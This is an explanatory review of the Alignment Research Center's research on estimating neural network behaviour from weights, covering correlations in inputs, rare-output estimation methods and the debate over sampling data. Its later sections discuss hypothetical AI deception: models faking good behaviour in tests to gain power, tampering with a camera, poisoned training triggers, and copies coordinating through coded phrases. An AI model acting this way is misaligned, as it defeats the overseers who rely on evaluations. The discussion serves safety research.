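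One method of removing the differences in covariance between classes applies a different transformation to each class, which makes the covariances exactly equal. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly on the transformed images. Two modern architectures also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply, and it ended up lower than on the original images. The transformations had left traces of the class in the higher-order statistics, and the networks had learned to use them. Nobody could have predicted this from the means and covariances, because they were the same for every class.

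To avoid such traces, Quirke and Belrose also tried methods that remove only part of the difference or adjust the images directly. Convolutional networks sometimes learned faster from these images than from images with only the means equalised. People could still easily recognise the directly adjusted images. Networks thus tend to use low-order statistics first, but some can learn well when most of that information is missing.

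Networks learn pairwise correlations first, and Batterman and Woodward cite this order of learning as support for their view that correlations in the data explain what networks do. The order fits their view if the correlations include higher-order ones. It does not show that pairwise correlations are enough for an explanation.

### Sequences of words

For text, the counterparts of means and covariances are the frequencies of short sequences. If one variable is 1 when the first token is "snow", another is 1 when the second token is "fell", and both are 0 otherwise, then the average of their product is the probability that the text begins with "snow fell". Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that averages of products of k such variables correspond to frequencies of groups of up to k tokens, including groups with gaps between the tokens.

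Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, was tested on two kinds of artificial text. One kind reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens in real text, and the other only the frequencies of adjacent pairs. Neither has the long-range correlations of real text. Pairs of non-adjacent tokens were left out because storing their frequencies would have taken too much memory.

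At first the language models followed the same pattern as the image networks, becoming good at predicting single-token text before pair-based text. Their loss on both kinds reached a low point after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again, and in the larger models it ended lower than before.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning, which means picking up regularities from the text a model has just read. At about the point in training when the loss started to fall, the largest model's predictions began to improve over the course of each artificial passage. A low loss at this stage may come from adapting to an unusual passage, so it doesn't show that the model relies on pair frequencies when it reads ordinary text.

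Chang and Bergen (2025), cited in *Position*, found that early in training, language models develop a subnetwork that predicts a token from the one before it, which also supports an early role for pairs. In-context learning, however, seems to depend on quite different properties of the data. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, described in the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), in-context learning emerged only if items occurred in bursts and there were many rare classes. Those experiments used artificial sequences. According to the review, researchers seldom change training data in a controlled way at realistic scale because it costs too much.

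It is still an open question how much of a fully trained language model's behaviour simple correlations account for. Belrose and colleagues tested sequences of at most four tokens, while dependence in real text extends over thousands of characters. They also measured how well models predict artificial text, which is different from using a list of frequencies to predict a model's behaviour on real text.

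### Estimating the accuracy of a model that finds the largest number

Most of the experiments above measured behaviour by running a network. ARC has tested heuristic estimates directly, but on inputs that a short formula specifies.

One estimate is the heuristic explanation of the small transformer for which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy bounds in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. The transformer reads k numbers and reports the largest, and Gabriel Wu (2024) describes the estimate in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. (The first author of ARC's work on wide random networks is Wilson Wu, a different person.)

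The model in Gabriel Wu's test takes ten numbers between 1 and 64 as input. It has about 8,500 weights and one attention layer, which sets how much each number influences the answer. The ten numbers are always different, and every such list is equally likely. The correlation between any two of them is only −1/63, so the inputs are almost independent.

The estimate covers each possible maximum v separately. Once v is fixed, the other numbers are a random selection from those below it. This accounts for the most important dependence in the problem, because every number is limited by the same maximum. The estimate then follows the model's calculation in three steps:

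- It finds the distribution of the raw attention scores from the weights. No presumption of independence is necessary here.
- It converts the scores into shares of influence. Each share depends on all ten scores, and the estimate treats these as independent.
- It adds up the contributions to the score of each possible answer, again as if they were independent, and converts the result into a probability.

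Each distribution is stored as ten numbers, which are the averages of its lowest tenth, next tenth and so on. These describe its shape better than a mean and variance would, but they don't record how different quantities vary together.

The trained model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99990, and the estimate was 0.99992, but a guess of 1 would also have been close. A harder test used 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every weight. The estimates rose and fell with the true values but were too high by 2.5 percentage points on average. Using more than ten numbers per distribution lowered the estimates, so the result depends partly on how finely the method divides each distribution.

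This shows that presuming independence can work inside a trained network once an explanation includes the right dependence. It does not test natural correlations, because the input numbers have almost none. Small models can be hard to understand even without such correlations. ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights trained on algorithmic tasks, as challenging test cases for interpretability.

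### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token next. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for simple sampling to be useful. Wu and Hilton got the true probabilities by running the model on more than four billion inputs.

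The inputs came from eight distributions in which each token was drawn independently of the others. One consisted of English words with their usual frequencies but in random order. Others imitated Python code or strings of hexadecimal characters in the same way. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) acknowledged that such distributions can't be very rich. Good results on them wouldn't show that a method can handle the correlations in real text.

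Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely and then corrects for the change. An input made 1,000 times as likely counts a thousandth as much. One version changed the probability of each input token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that produce the target.

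A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n random inputs and records the values in the last hidden layer. It then splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, presumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial records, and the estimate is the fraction of them that produce the target token. Sorting the parts avoids checking every combination.

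Suppose the target appears only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 1,000 runs. If the parts are independent, the target has a probability of one in a million. A sample of 65,000 runs will probably not contain it, but will contain about 65 examples of each unusual value, and multiplying the two observed frequencies gives roughly the right probability. This estimate will be too low if the two values occur together more often than they would by chance, and too high if they do so less often.

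Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition on average. Changing tokens separately worked better for the smaller models, and the random walk worked better for the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition beat a method that fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The Gaussian method did barely better than always guessing the best constant. Hilton explained that a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the model's scores did not describe their tails well. So non-Gaussian structure mattered even though the input tokens were independent.

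The independence-based method therefore did worse than importance sampling on inputs that should have suited it. It also measures the correlations by running the model and uses the weights only for the last step, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which would be infeasible for a model that computed SHA-256.

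The ranking also depends on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton's loss penalises underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates.

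They also point out that quadratic logit decomposition ensures its two parts are uncorrelated, but the parts can still depend on each other because the values inside language models have heavy tails and extreme outliers. In their experiments, the method tended to overestimate rare probabilities.

Their alternative reaches the rare output in stages. It starts with a collection of hidden-layer values, keeps those closest to producing that output, and replaces the rest with varied copies of the ones it kept. It repeats this until the output appears, then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the output's probability. If a tenth is kept at each of seven stages, the estimate is one in ten million. This method does not presume that the two parts are independent, but it draws the copies from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the hidden-layer values, and the estimate will be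 wrong if that distribution is.

When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it mostly overestimated. Parulekar and Liu worked in Wu and Hilton's setting, so their comparison doesn't test the methods on natural text either.

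Wu and Hilton list the use of independent tokens as one of the two main limitations of their experiments. One of their importance sampling methods requires independence by definition, and independence made the other much easier to run. For future work, they suggest taking the inputs from a separate generative model. The tokens could then depend on one another much as they do in real text, and the input distribution would still be precisely defined.

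## Describing the inputs by a model that generates them

Wu and Hilton suggest taking the inputs from a generative model, which turns independent random numbers into artificial images or text. The random numbers stand for hidden causes, such as the lighting in a photograph or the topic of a page, and the model computes the pixels or words from them. An explanation that includes such a model presumes independence only for the hidden causes. It doesn't have to list the correlations between pixels or words, because they follow from the model's computation.

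### One equation for many correlations

The simplest version is factor analysis, an old statistical method. If x is a list of pixels and z a shorter list of hidden causes, then

x = Bz + ε

The causes are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix B gives the effect of each cause on each pixel, and the noise ε is independent across pixels. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of the noise variances, the covariance matrix of x is BBᵀ + Ψ.

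The 100 pixels with pairwise correlations of 0.5 need only one cause, their common shade. Its effect on every pixel is √0.5, and each noise variance is 0.5. The covariance of any two pixels is √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The model's 200 numbers, an effect and a noise variance for each pixel, determine all 4,950 correlations. With 20 causes, a model of a 32 × 32 image would need about 21,500 numbers, while a list of the correlations would need about 524,000.

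The model also makes variances easier to calculate. For the unit that adds up all 100 pixels, the shade contributes (100 × √0.5)² = 5,000 to the variance and the noise contributes 50. This gives the same total as before, 5,050, without summing 9,900 covariances.

A model like this never implies that a square has a negative average. In the earlier example, the correlation between X and Y is 0.9, as is the correlation between Y and Z. If one cause produces both correlations and has effects a, b and c on X, Y and Z, then ab = bc = 0.9, and the correlation between X and Z is ac = 0.81/b². With variances of 1, no effect can exceed 1, so this correlation lies between 0.81 and 1. The maximum-entropy answer is 0.81, which requires b = 1, where Y is itself the cause.

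If the causes and the noise are Gaussian, x is Gaussian too, so factor analysis of this kind shortens the list of covariances but can't describe heavy tails. A cause that multiplies other variables can produce heavy tails. Suppose the outputs of 100 edge filters are s × gᵢ, where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians and s is the contrast of the patch. Every pair of outputs has zero covariance, but high contrast tends to make them all large in magnitude at once. If s² has an exponential distribution with mean 1, each output has a Laplace distribution with variance 1. Two outputs then both exceed 3 with probability 0.0003, about six times what independence would predict. The outputs have 5,050 non-zero fourth-order cumulants, all due to the shared variable s.

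### Gaussians, mixtures and neural generators

In a mixture of Gaussians, one of the hidden causes is a group label. The model picks group k with probability πₖ, then draws x from that group's Gaussian. Suppose an edge filter's output has variance 0.5 on the 90% of patches that are smooth and 5.5 on the 10% that contain an edge. The overall variance is 1, but the output exceeds 3 about 1% of the time, compared with 0.135% for a single Gaussian with the same variance.

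We can run covariance propagation separately for each group and average the results with weights πₖ. The amount of computation grows with the number of groups, which can be very large when several causes vary independently. If a picture has four positions and any of ten kinds of object can appear at each, there are 10,000 combinations. A mixture with too few groups misses this structure. The artificial CIFAR-10 images of Belrose and colleagues missed it because they used only one Gaussian per class.

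A neural generator turns random inputs into data such as images or text. A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and uses a network to remove the noise in many small steps until an image remains. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number between 0 and 1 can be used to choose one. For example, if "snow" has probability 0.2, it can be chosen whenever the number is below 0.2. In both cases the generator is a fixed function g whose only random inputs are the seeds z. If f is the network under study, the quantity to estimate is the average of f(g(z)) over z.

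The generator and the network together form one larger network with independent inputs, which is the setting that Wu and colleagues study. However, the generator has trained weights and adds many layers. A six-layer diffusion model that takes 20 steps puts 120 layers before the network under study. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the advantage of third-order cumulant propagation had almost disappeared at a depth of 32 layers.

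| Input model | Hidden causes | Dependence it can describe | What an estimate has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Gaussian factors | Means and covariances | Propagate once |
| Mixture of Gaussians | A label and Gaussian factors | Also heavy tails, and covariances that vary between groups | Propagate once per group |
| Diffusion or language model | Random seeds | Almost any, if training succeeds | Propagate through the generator and then the network |

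### Fitting the inputs and computing the rest

In June 2026 Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center proposed a way to use such models when the input distribution is available only through examples. It has three steps:

- Assume a family of possible input distributions.
- Use the examples to fit the family's parameters.
- Calculate the network's average behaviour on the fitted distribution from its weights.

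The family might consist of Gaussians whose covariances follow a power law, or everything a diffusion model of a certain depth can produce from Gaussian noise. Winer accepts sampling as a way to learn about the data, though not about the network. He expects the method to need fewer examples and less computation than running the network on every example.

His simplest case is a single Gaussian input with known variance and unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 0.00135. The sampling estimate is the fraction of T examples that exceed 3, and its expected squared error is 0.00135 × 0.99865/T, or about 1.35 × 10⁻³/T.

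Winer's method uses the same examples to estimate the mean, then calculates the chance that a Gaussian with this mean exceeds 3. The estimated mean has a squared error of 1/T. A small error in the mean changes the calculated chance by that error times the Gaussian's density at 3, which is 0.0044. The squared error of the final estimate is therefore about 0.0044²/T, or 2 × 10⁻⁵/T, roughly 70 times smaller than for sampling.

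With 1,000 examples, the fitted estimate is typically off by about 0.00014, a tenth of the true value. Sampling is typically off by 0.0012, and about a quarter of the time no example exceeds 3. The fitted estimate does better because every example helps estimate the mean, while only one in 740 exceeds 3.

The gain depends on the question. For a threshold of 5, the squared error is about 130,000 times smaller than with sampling. If the network outputs its input unchanged, both methods return the average of the examples and there is no gain. The gain also shrinks when there are more parameters to fit. If the variance is unknown as well, the gain at a threshold of 3 falls from 70-fold to about 12-fold.

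The last step, calculating the average from the weights, is exact in this example. For a deep network, it adds its own error, which more examples don't remove.

### When the assumed family is wrong

If the inputs have a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the chance of exceeding 3 is 0.0072. The fitted Gaussian gets the mean and variance right, so its estimate converges to 0.00135, about 0.006 too low. Sampling has an expected squared error of 0.0071/T, which falls below the fitted estimate's squared error after roughly 200 examples. With a million examples, sampling is typically within about 1% of the true value, while the fitted estimate is less than a fifth of it.

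The method failed because the assumed family did not include the right distribution, not because the examples held too little information. Typically, 200 examples favour the Laplace over the assumed family by odds of around a million to one. Fitting the centre of a Laplace distribution would give about 1/140 of the squared error of sampling.

Adding another candidate is easy in one dimension, but nobody can list all the candidates for photographs or text, and we often can't use examples to distinguish between them in the part of the distribution that matters. The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines an AI system that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears only twice. Presuming independence gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion, that a prompt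 has all three.

A hidden cause could make this estimate far too low. Suppose one prompt in 500 comes from a hostile writer, and each property appears independently in a tenth of those prompts. Each property then appears in two prompts out of 10,000, as observed, but all three appear together in one prompt out of 500,000, which is 250,000 times the naive estimate. Even so, more than half of samples of 10,000 prompts would contain no prompt with two or more of the properties.

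Matolcsi points out that such a correlation is a fact about the world that the network's weights need not contain. He reports ARC's reply that an estimate only has to reflect correlations the network has learned. He finds this reasonable but doubts that such estimates would be much use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a network may have learned nothing about how often users will trigger that misbehaviour.

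There are inputs that no practical generator would produce. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Paul Christiano, an AI system behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. A generator built today would have an astronomically small probability of producing those factors. Even a perfect estimate of the average would be close to zero, although the input might well occur once computers are powerful enough to find the factors. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem but has not proposed a solution.

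### The generator is another unexplained network

A more general objection is that a trained generator doesn't remove the problem, because it is itself a neural network that nobody can explain. To calculate the average of f(g(z)) from the weights, an estimator has to track the dependences through g before it reaches f. Training has fitted g's weights to the correlations in real data, so the good results for random networks don't carry over to g.

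One reply is that having to explain the generator too is no special obstacle if explaining any network takes only a modest fraction of the compute used to train it. If that fraction were 10%, for example, explaining both networks would add 10% to the total compute used to train them.

The reply depends on ARC's method already working on networks trained on real data. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the underlying assumption as a bet that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include applying its methods to models trained on real-world data, before AI makes its work obsolete. Winer admits that ARC has spent "very little time" on real data, though he thinks the problem now consists of well-defined technical questions.

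An estimate depends on how often the generator writes "Christmas" near "December", not on why it does. The generator's weights and the distribution of its seeds completely determine this frequency, though calculating it is still hard. A full account of why the generator does this would be circular, because it would have to describe real text, which is what the generator was supposed to describe. Much of an explanation could also be wasted on details of the generator that make no difference to the network under study.

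Another reply is to treat the generator as part of the data and sample from it. Researchers could produce as many artificial inputs as they liked, measure their covariances and some of their higher cumulants, and pass these statistics through the network. The generator would then need no explanation. However, any errors in the generator would remain no matter how many inputs it produced, as they did with the fitted Gaussian. Measuring structure that appears in one input in a billion would also require billions of artificial inputs. This reply therefore works best for common behaviour, which ordinary sampling already handles well.

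### Models of a layer's activations

An explanation can also include dependences inside the network by modelling the distribution of a layer's outputs, called its activations. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to do this for each layer in turn, starting from the input distribution. If the models are Gaussian, this method is covariance propagation. A richer model treats the activations as a sum of features, which are fixed directions whose strengths vary between inputs. It assumes that the strengths are independent and gives each its own distribution. This is the factor equation with non-Gaussian causes, and a layer can have more features than units. The hope is that the presumption of independence approximately holds for the features, even if the units are strongly correlated.

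Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for features of this kind. A sparse autoencoder encodes each activation as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs it. *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders* (Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, 2024) proves that the usual training objective is equivalent to fitting a generative model in which the feature strengths are independent and exponentially distributed, and the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise. The proof treats the encoder's output as the exact strengths. Real features need not be independent. For example, a text that contains a "December" feature is more likely to contain a "Christmas" feature too, but predicting one from the other doesn't improve an autoencoder's score on the objective.

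*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture instead. It divides the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 groups and describes each group by a centre and ten Gaussian factors. For example, a narrow group for the token "National" had factors that reflected the context, and a broad group for films had factors that separated genres. The covariances between units therefore differ between groups, and a single Gaussian for the layer would average over these differences. In most tests, pushing activations towards a group's centre controlled the model's output better than using features from sparse autoencoders. The paper evaluates the mixture for interpretation and control, but does not use it to predict a network's average behaviour.

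A diffusion model can also generate activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues trained several diffusion models on a billion activations each. They compared the generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, where a lower value means a closer match. For a small Llama model, the distance was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder started from real activations and the diffusion model started from noise. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22.

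This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so a single fitted Gaussian would score almost perfectly. In a more demanding test on a larger Llama model, Luo and colleagues added some noise to real activations, used a diffusion model to restore them, and put them back into the language model. Its loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder. The diffusion models treat each token separately, so they do not describe how activations at different positions in a text depend on one another. In the main experiments, they also cover only a single layer.

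All these models learn from sampled activations, so they can miss rare features. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, there is a 90% chance that it never appears among 100 million activations, the number that Shafran and colleagues used for each mixture. With a billion activations, the chance is still 37%. ARC worries that such features may matter most for predicting a catastrophe.

Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson show how to fit a model of one layer to the model of the layer before, without running any inputs. If the features are independent, any weighted sum of activations is a sum of independent quantities, and a computer can work out its whole distribution by adding them one at a time. The method handles networks in which each layer passes only one weighted sum through a nonlinear function, so an ordinary layer of n units has to be split into about n such layers. The input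 distribution must already consist of independent features plus Gaussian noise, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of weighted sums used to infer each feature. They describe the method's applicability as fairly narrow.

Even without samples, the model may leave out rare features, because the training objective is still an average. If leaving out a feature makes the description of an input 100 bits longer, but only for one input in a billion, the average increases by a ten-millionth of a bit, so the objective barely rewards including the feature. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about catastrophes but almost uninformative about typical inputs. ARC considers how to choose a better objective one of the main open questions.

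Modelling one layer at a time can also miss how earlier layers computed their values. In ARC's example, the first layer outputs its input x and h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function that is 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the average output is 1. But a model too simple to capture the relation between x and h(x) treats the first layer's result as a coin flip and estimates the average at 1/2. It is easy to specify that both layers compute h(x), but only in a model that covers them together.

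Using one probability distribution for all the layers creates another difficulty. If the distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. A distribution limited to combinations that some input produces can't assign any probability to a catastrophe unless it includes an input that causes one. Such inputs may be impossible to find, even when it is reasonable to think they might exist. ARC suggests tracking properties such as moments without requiring that any distribution have them, but this could again produce negative estimates for squares.

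## What may be learned from data and what must be derived from the network

Most of these models learn from samples, but ARC wants to derive a network's behaviour from its weights. Researchers can combine the two approaches by measuring facts about the inputs and deriving facts about the network, as ARC has proposed. When inputs are correlated, however, it is hard to say which facts should be measured and which derived.

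### Deductive and inductive estimates

A deductive estimate, which ARC also calls mechanistic, follows from the structure of the network. An inductive estimate, such as one from sampling, assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. ARC gives the example of a circuit with n input bits that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling gives an average output of 1, while a deductive estimator with no structural reason to expect this gives 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 if n is 20.

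If the circuit does always output 1, the deductive estimate is about as wrong as possible. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving it. Sampling shows that the outputs have some reason, but not what it is. One circuit may always output 1 because its last gate has a constant input. Another may output 1 unless its first 40 bits match a stored password. An explanation would distinguish these circuits, but a hundred random tests almost certainly would not.

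Sampling is more reliable than this example suggests. If fewer than 97% of all inputs gave a 1, a hundred random inputs would all give a 1 less than 5% of the time. This is true of any circuit, even one built to deceive, because its builder can't know which inputs the tester will draw. Sampling fails when the bad inputs are too rare to turn up in the sample, or when later inputs come from a different distribution.

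The second of these failures is an old philosophical problem. The textbook section *Limitations* quotes David Hume's view that experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about objects we haven't experienced. It also describes the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that data alone give no reason to prefer one way of predicting unseen cases over another, so a learner needs a prior preference for some hypotheses.

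Deductive estimates also depend on assumptions, and they do well when those assumptions are right. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives an example from number theory. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If we estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) by sampling 10,000 of them, the estimate is typically off by 0.01.

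Winer's deductive estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. It can check the same 10,000 numbers, but it divides their total by 2³⁰ instead of by 10,000, so its estimate stays very close to 0. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is about 0.00003 away from 0, and the deductive estimate is around 300 times more accurate than sampling. If they don't, the deductive estimate could be very poor, and ARC claims that somebody could then supply an argument that corrects it. The estimator can choose its 10,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

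The same rule applies to the parts of a network. Suppose a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 are correlated on 100 samples. According to Winer, a mechanistic estimator must not generalize that correlation beyond the samples, even if they came from a mechanistically derived model of layer 4.

### Facts that are not in the weights

To use Winer's example, we can't derive from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help or relationship advice, so we have to count. We also have to measure the correlation between neighbouring pixels and how often "December" occurs near "Christmas" from data.

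Once researchers have measured such facts, deriving a result can give the same answer as sampling it. Suppose one researcher measures the covariances between pixels in 1,000 photographs and uses the weights to derive the variance of one weighted sum in the first layer. Another runs the same photographs through the network and measures that variance directly. They get exactly the same number, because the variance of a weighted sum in any sample depends only on the weights and the sample's covariances. ARC's rule allows only the first method. The results start to differ after the activation function, where the first researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution, such as a Gaussian.

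A more detailed description of the data makes the difference even smaller. The most detailed description lists all 1,000 photographs and gives each a probability of 1/1,000. The network's exact average output over this distribution is its average over the 1,000 photographs, so deriving it requires running them all through the network, which is sampling.

The statement "this network behaves well on 99.99% of inputs" is also technically a fact about the data, since it gives the probability of a certain set of inputs. If researchers could take any measured fact about the data as given, the ban on sampling the network would have no effect, so there must be a limit on which facts they may use.

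### The case for sampling nature

Winer's reason for treating data and network differently is that training has optimised only one of them. His argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Measurement is the only way to find out how often different inputs occur.
2. Black-box tests are unsafe for something that has been optimised to pass them.
3. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.
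4. Nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in this way.
5. Researchers may therefore learn about the source of the data from samples, as long as their understanding of the network is mechanistic.

*Returning to ARC* gives reasons to take the possibility of deception seriously. Developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, which could produce systems that still pursue reward but try harder to avoid penalties. An AI system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, and according to Christiano, current systems are fully aware that they are being evaluated. Good test results would be weak evidence that such a system was aligned. The argument requires only that some future network might be deceptive in this way, not that any present network is.

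Winer's argument is weak where it infers from the absence of an opponent that sampling is safe. Fifty years of river records will probably not include a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, even if nobody chose the records to exclude it. The fitted Gaussian gave estimates that were far too low for heavy-tailed data that nobody had tampered with. The argument rules out deliberate selection of what the samples show, but rare inputs and a wrongly chosen family of distributions can still cause errors.

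### When somebody has shaped the inputs

The premise that nothing has optimised nature is false for some inputs. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Suppose an attacker plants documents that train a network to reveal passwords whenever it reads an odd phrase, and the phrase occurs in one document in a million. A sample of 100,000 documents has about a 90% chance of not containing the phrase, so an input model fitted to that sample will probably give it almost no probability.

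An analysis of the weights might still show what the network does when it reads the phrase. But that behavior would barely change an estimate averaged over the fitted inputs, even though the attacker can use the phrase as often as they like.

Text written by AI systems is a more common problem. In August 2026 a postdoctoral mathematician from outside ARC, who had applied unsuccessfully to a research programme with it, assessed ARC's agenda. The mathematician pointed out that users paste AI output into their questions, that systems retrieve documents other systems wrote, and that AI agents often take one another's output as input. Many inputs therefore come from systems trained by gradient descent, like the network under study.

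According to the assessment, the purpose of sampling these inputs is to reveal human preferences, and sampling would no longer do that, although it would still describe the inputs correctly. This partly misses Winer's point, because he wants samples to show how often different inputs occur and treats what to align a system to as a separate problem.

AI-written inputs cause more trouble for Winer's description of mechanistic analysis as breaking a large, frightening object into simple pieces that can't conspire. If copies of one network write each other's inputs, the network and its inputs could conspire. For example, one copy might write a coded phrase that makes another misbehave, and it might do so only in situations that no sample included.

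One remedy is to treat the network that generates the inputs as part of the computation and analyse it mechanistically too. This requires that network's weights, which a rival company is unlikely to share.

Users also adapt to a system after its release. For example, an unusual wording that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions might occur in one request in ten million, then in one in ten thousand after somebody posts it online. An estimate based on the earlier requests would then be 1,000 times too low. People who search for such wordings are optimising their inputs against the network, much as training optimised the network to satisfy people. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asks more generally what happens when a system's own actions change the situations it meets later.

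According to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, learning a robust classifier from samples of past inputs requires some assumption about how the training distribution is related to the later one. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that true data-generating distributions do not exist and that presuming one is not always a good way to model data. On this view, "the parameters of nature" belong to a model that researchers chose, and someone has to defend that choice.

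Christiano, ARC's executive director, accepts part of this. In the discussion of his post, he says that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses that generalise well. The argument for sampling nature is therefore strongest for data that nobody shaped with an AI system in mind, such as the photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in the 1990s, and weaker for the requests that a widely used chatbot receives.

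### Brute facts and good behaviour

The most detailed criticism of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach to real data comes from David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. His main concern is with empirical regularities, which are facts about the data that an explanation takes as given because nothing inside the network explains them. In 2025 he called them his biggest fear about finding explanations and the main point on which he expected the project to fail.

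His example is that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons for this include the 2008 election, the conditions that led to its result, and eventually the whole history of the universe. None of that is inside GPT-2, so an explanation of the network can only take it as given that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text.

Suppose that a model behaves nicely in every test in which the prompt asks it to. If we also accepted this as an empirical regularity that needs no further explanation, our explanation of the model would be useless for safety. The model might behave nicely because it wants power and has worked out that pretending to be nice during tests will help it get power. ARC's methods are supposed to find this kind of reason, but we would not look for it if we had already accepted the good behaviour as a brute fact.

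Matolcsi knows of no rule that accepts the first fact and rejects the second. Both are regularities in the model's outputs, and both stem from the training data. He doubts that one can easily separate facts about the world, which might be accepted without explanation, from facts about the model's thinking, which would need one. An explanation may also need to cover some of the model's beliefs about the world. For example, to estimate how likely a signal for a coup is to appear after deployment, researchers would need to explain what the model expects to encounter once deployed.

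The problem grows when a system uses outside tools. If it solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to include facts about the internet or human nature. ARC concluded that an explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining how often the system really succeeds, rather than how often it predicts it will.

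Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. We expect food on a shop's shelves tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we don't know where the food comes from. An explanation of a system that deals with people or other AI systems will need similar inferences from goals and competence to outcomes.

But suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the whole explanation of why the diamond appears on camera is that a competent system has the goal of making it appear there. That explanation is equally true of a system that protects the diamond and of one that tampers with the camera. Matolcsi could not say how much of an explanation may consist of such steps.

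ARC's work on small algorithmic tasks avoids all these questions. One of its test problems is a network trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Both the task and the distribution of lists have exact definitions, so the network's accuracy is a mathematical fact, and in principle everything about it has an explanation. Matolcsi accepts such tasks as a warm-up but worries that they leave out the part he considers hardest.

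### ARC's replies

Jacob Hilton of ARC first replied that the research could be worthwhile without a complete alignment plan. He thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments would very probably be useful for something if ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that such a framework would also have to handle empirical regularities. He strongly suspected that these regularities would matter even for a single method meant to explain many different networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

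After discussing this with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application can avoid the problem of empirical regularities, if only because any model that might pose an alignment problem will have learned from real data. The only possible exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. He did not find this compelling, because the model would still have learned from real data, and explaining a formal event might require facts about that data. Restricting the estimates to formal definitions would also make them less useful. He still preferred to develop formal explanations first, because that would make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete, but he agreed that some work on both in parallel was worthwhile.

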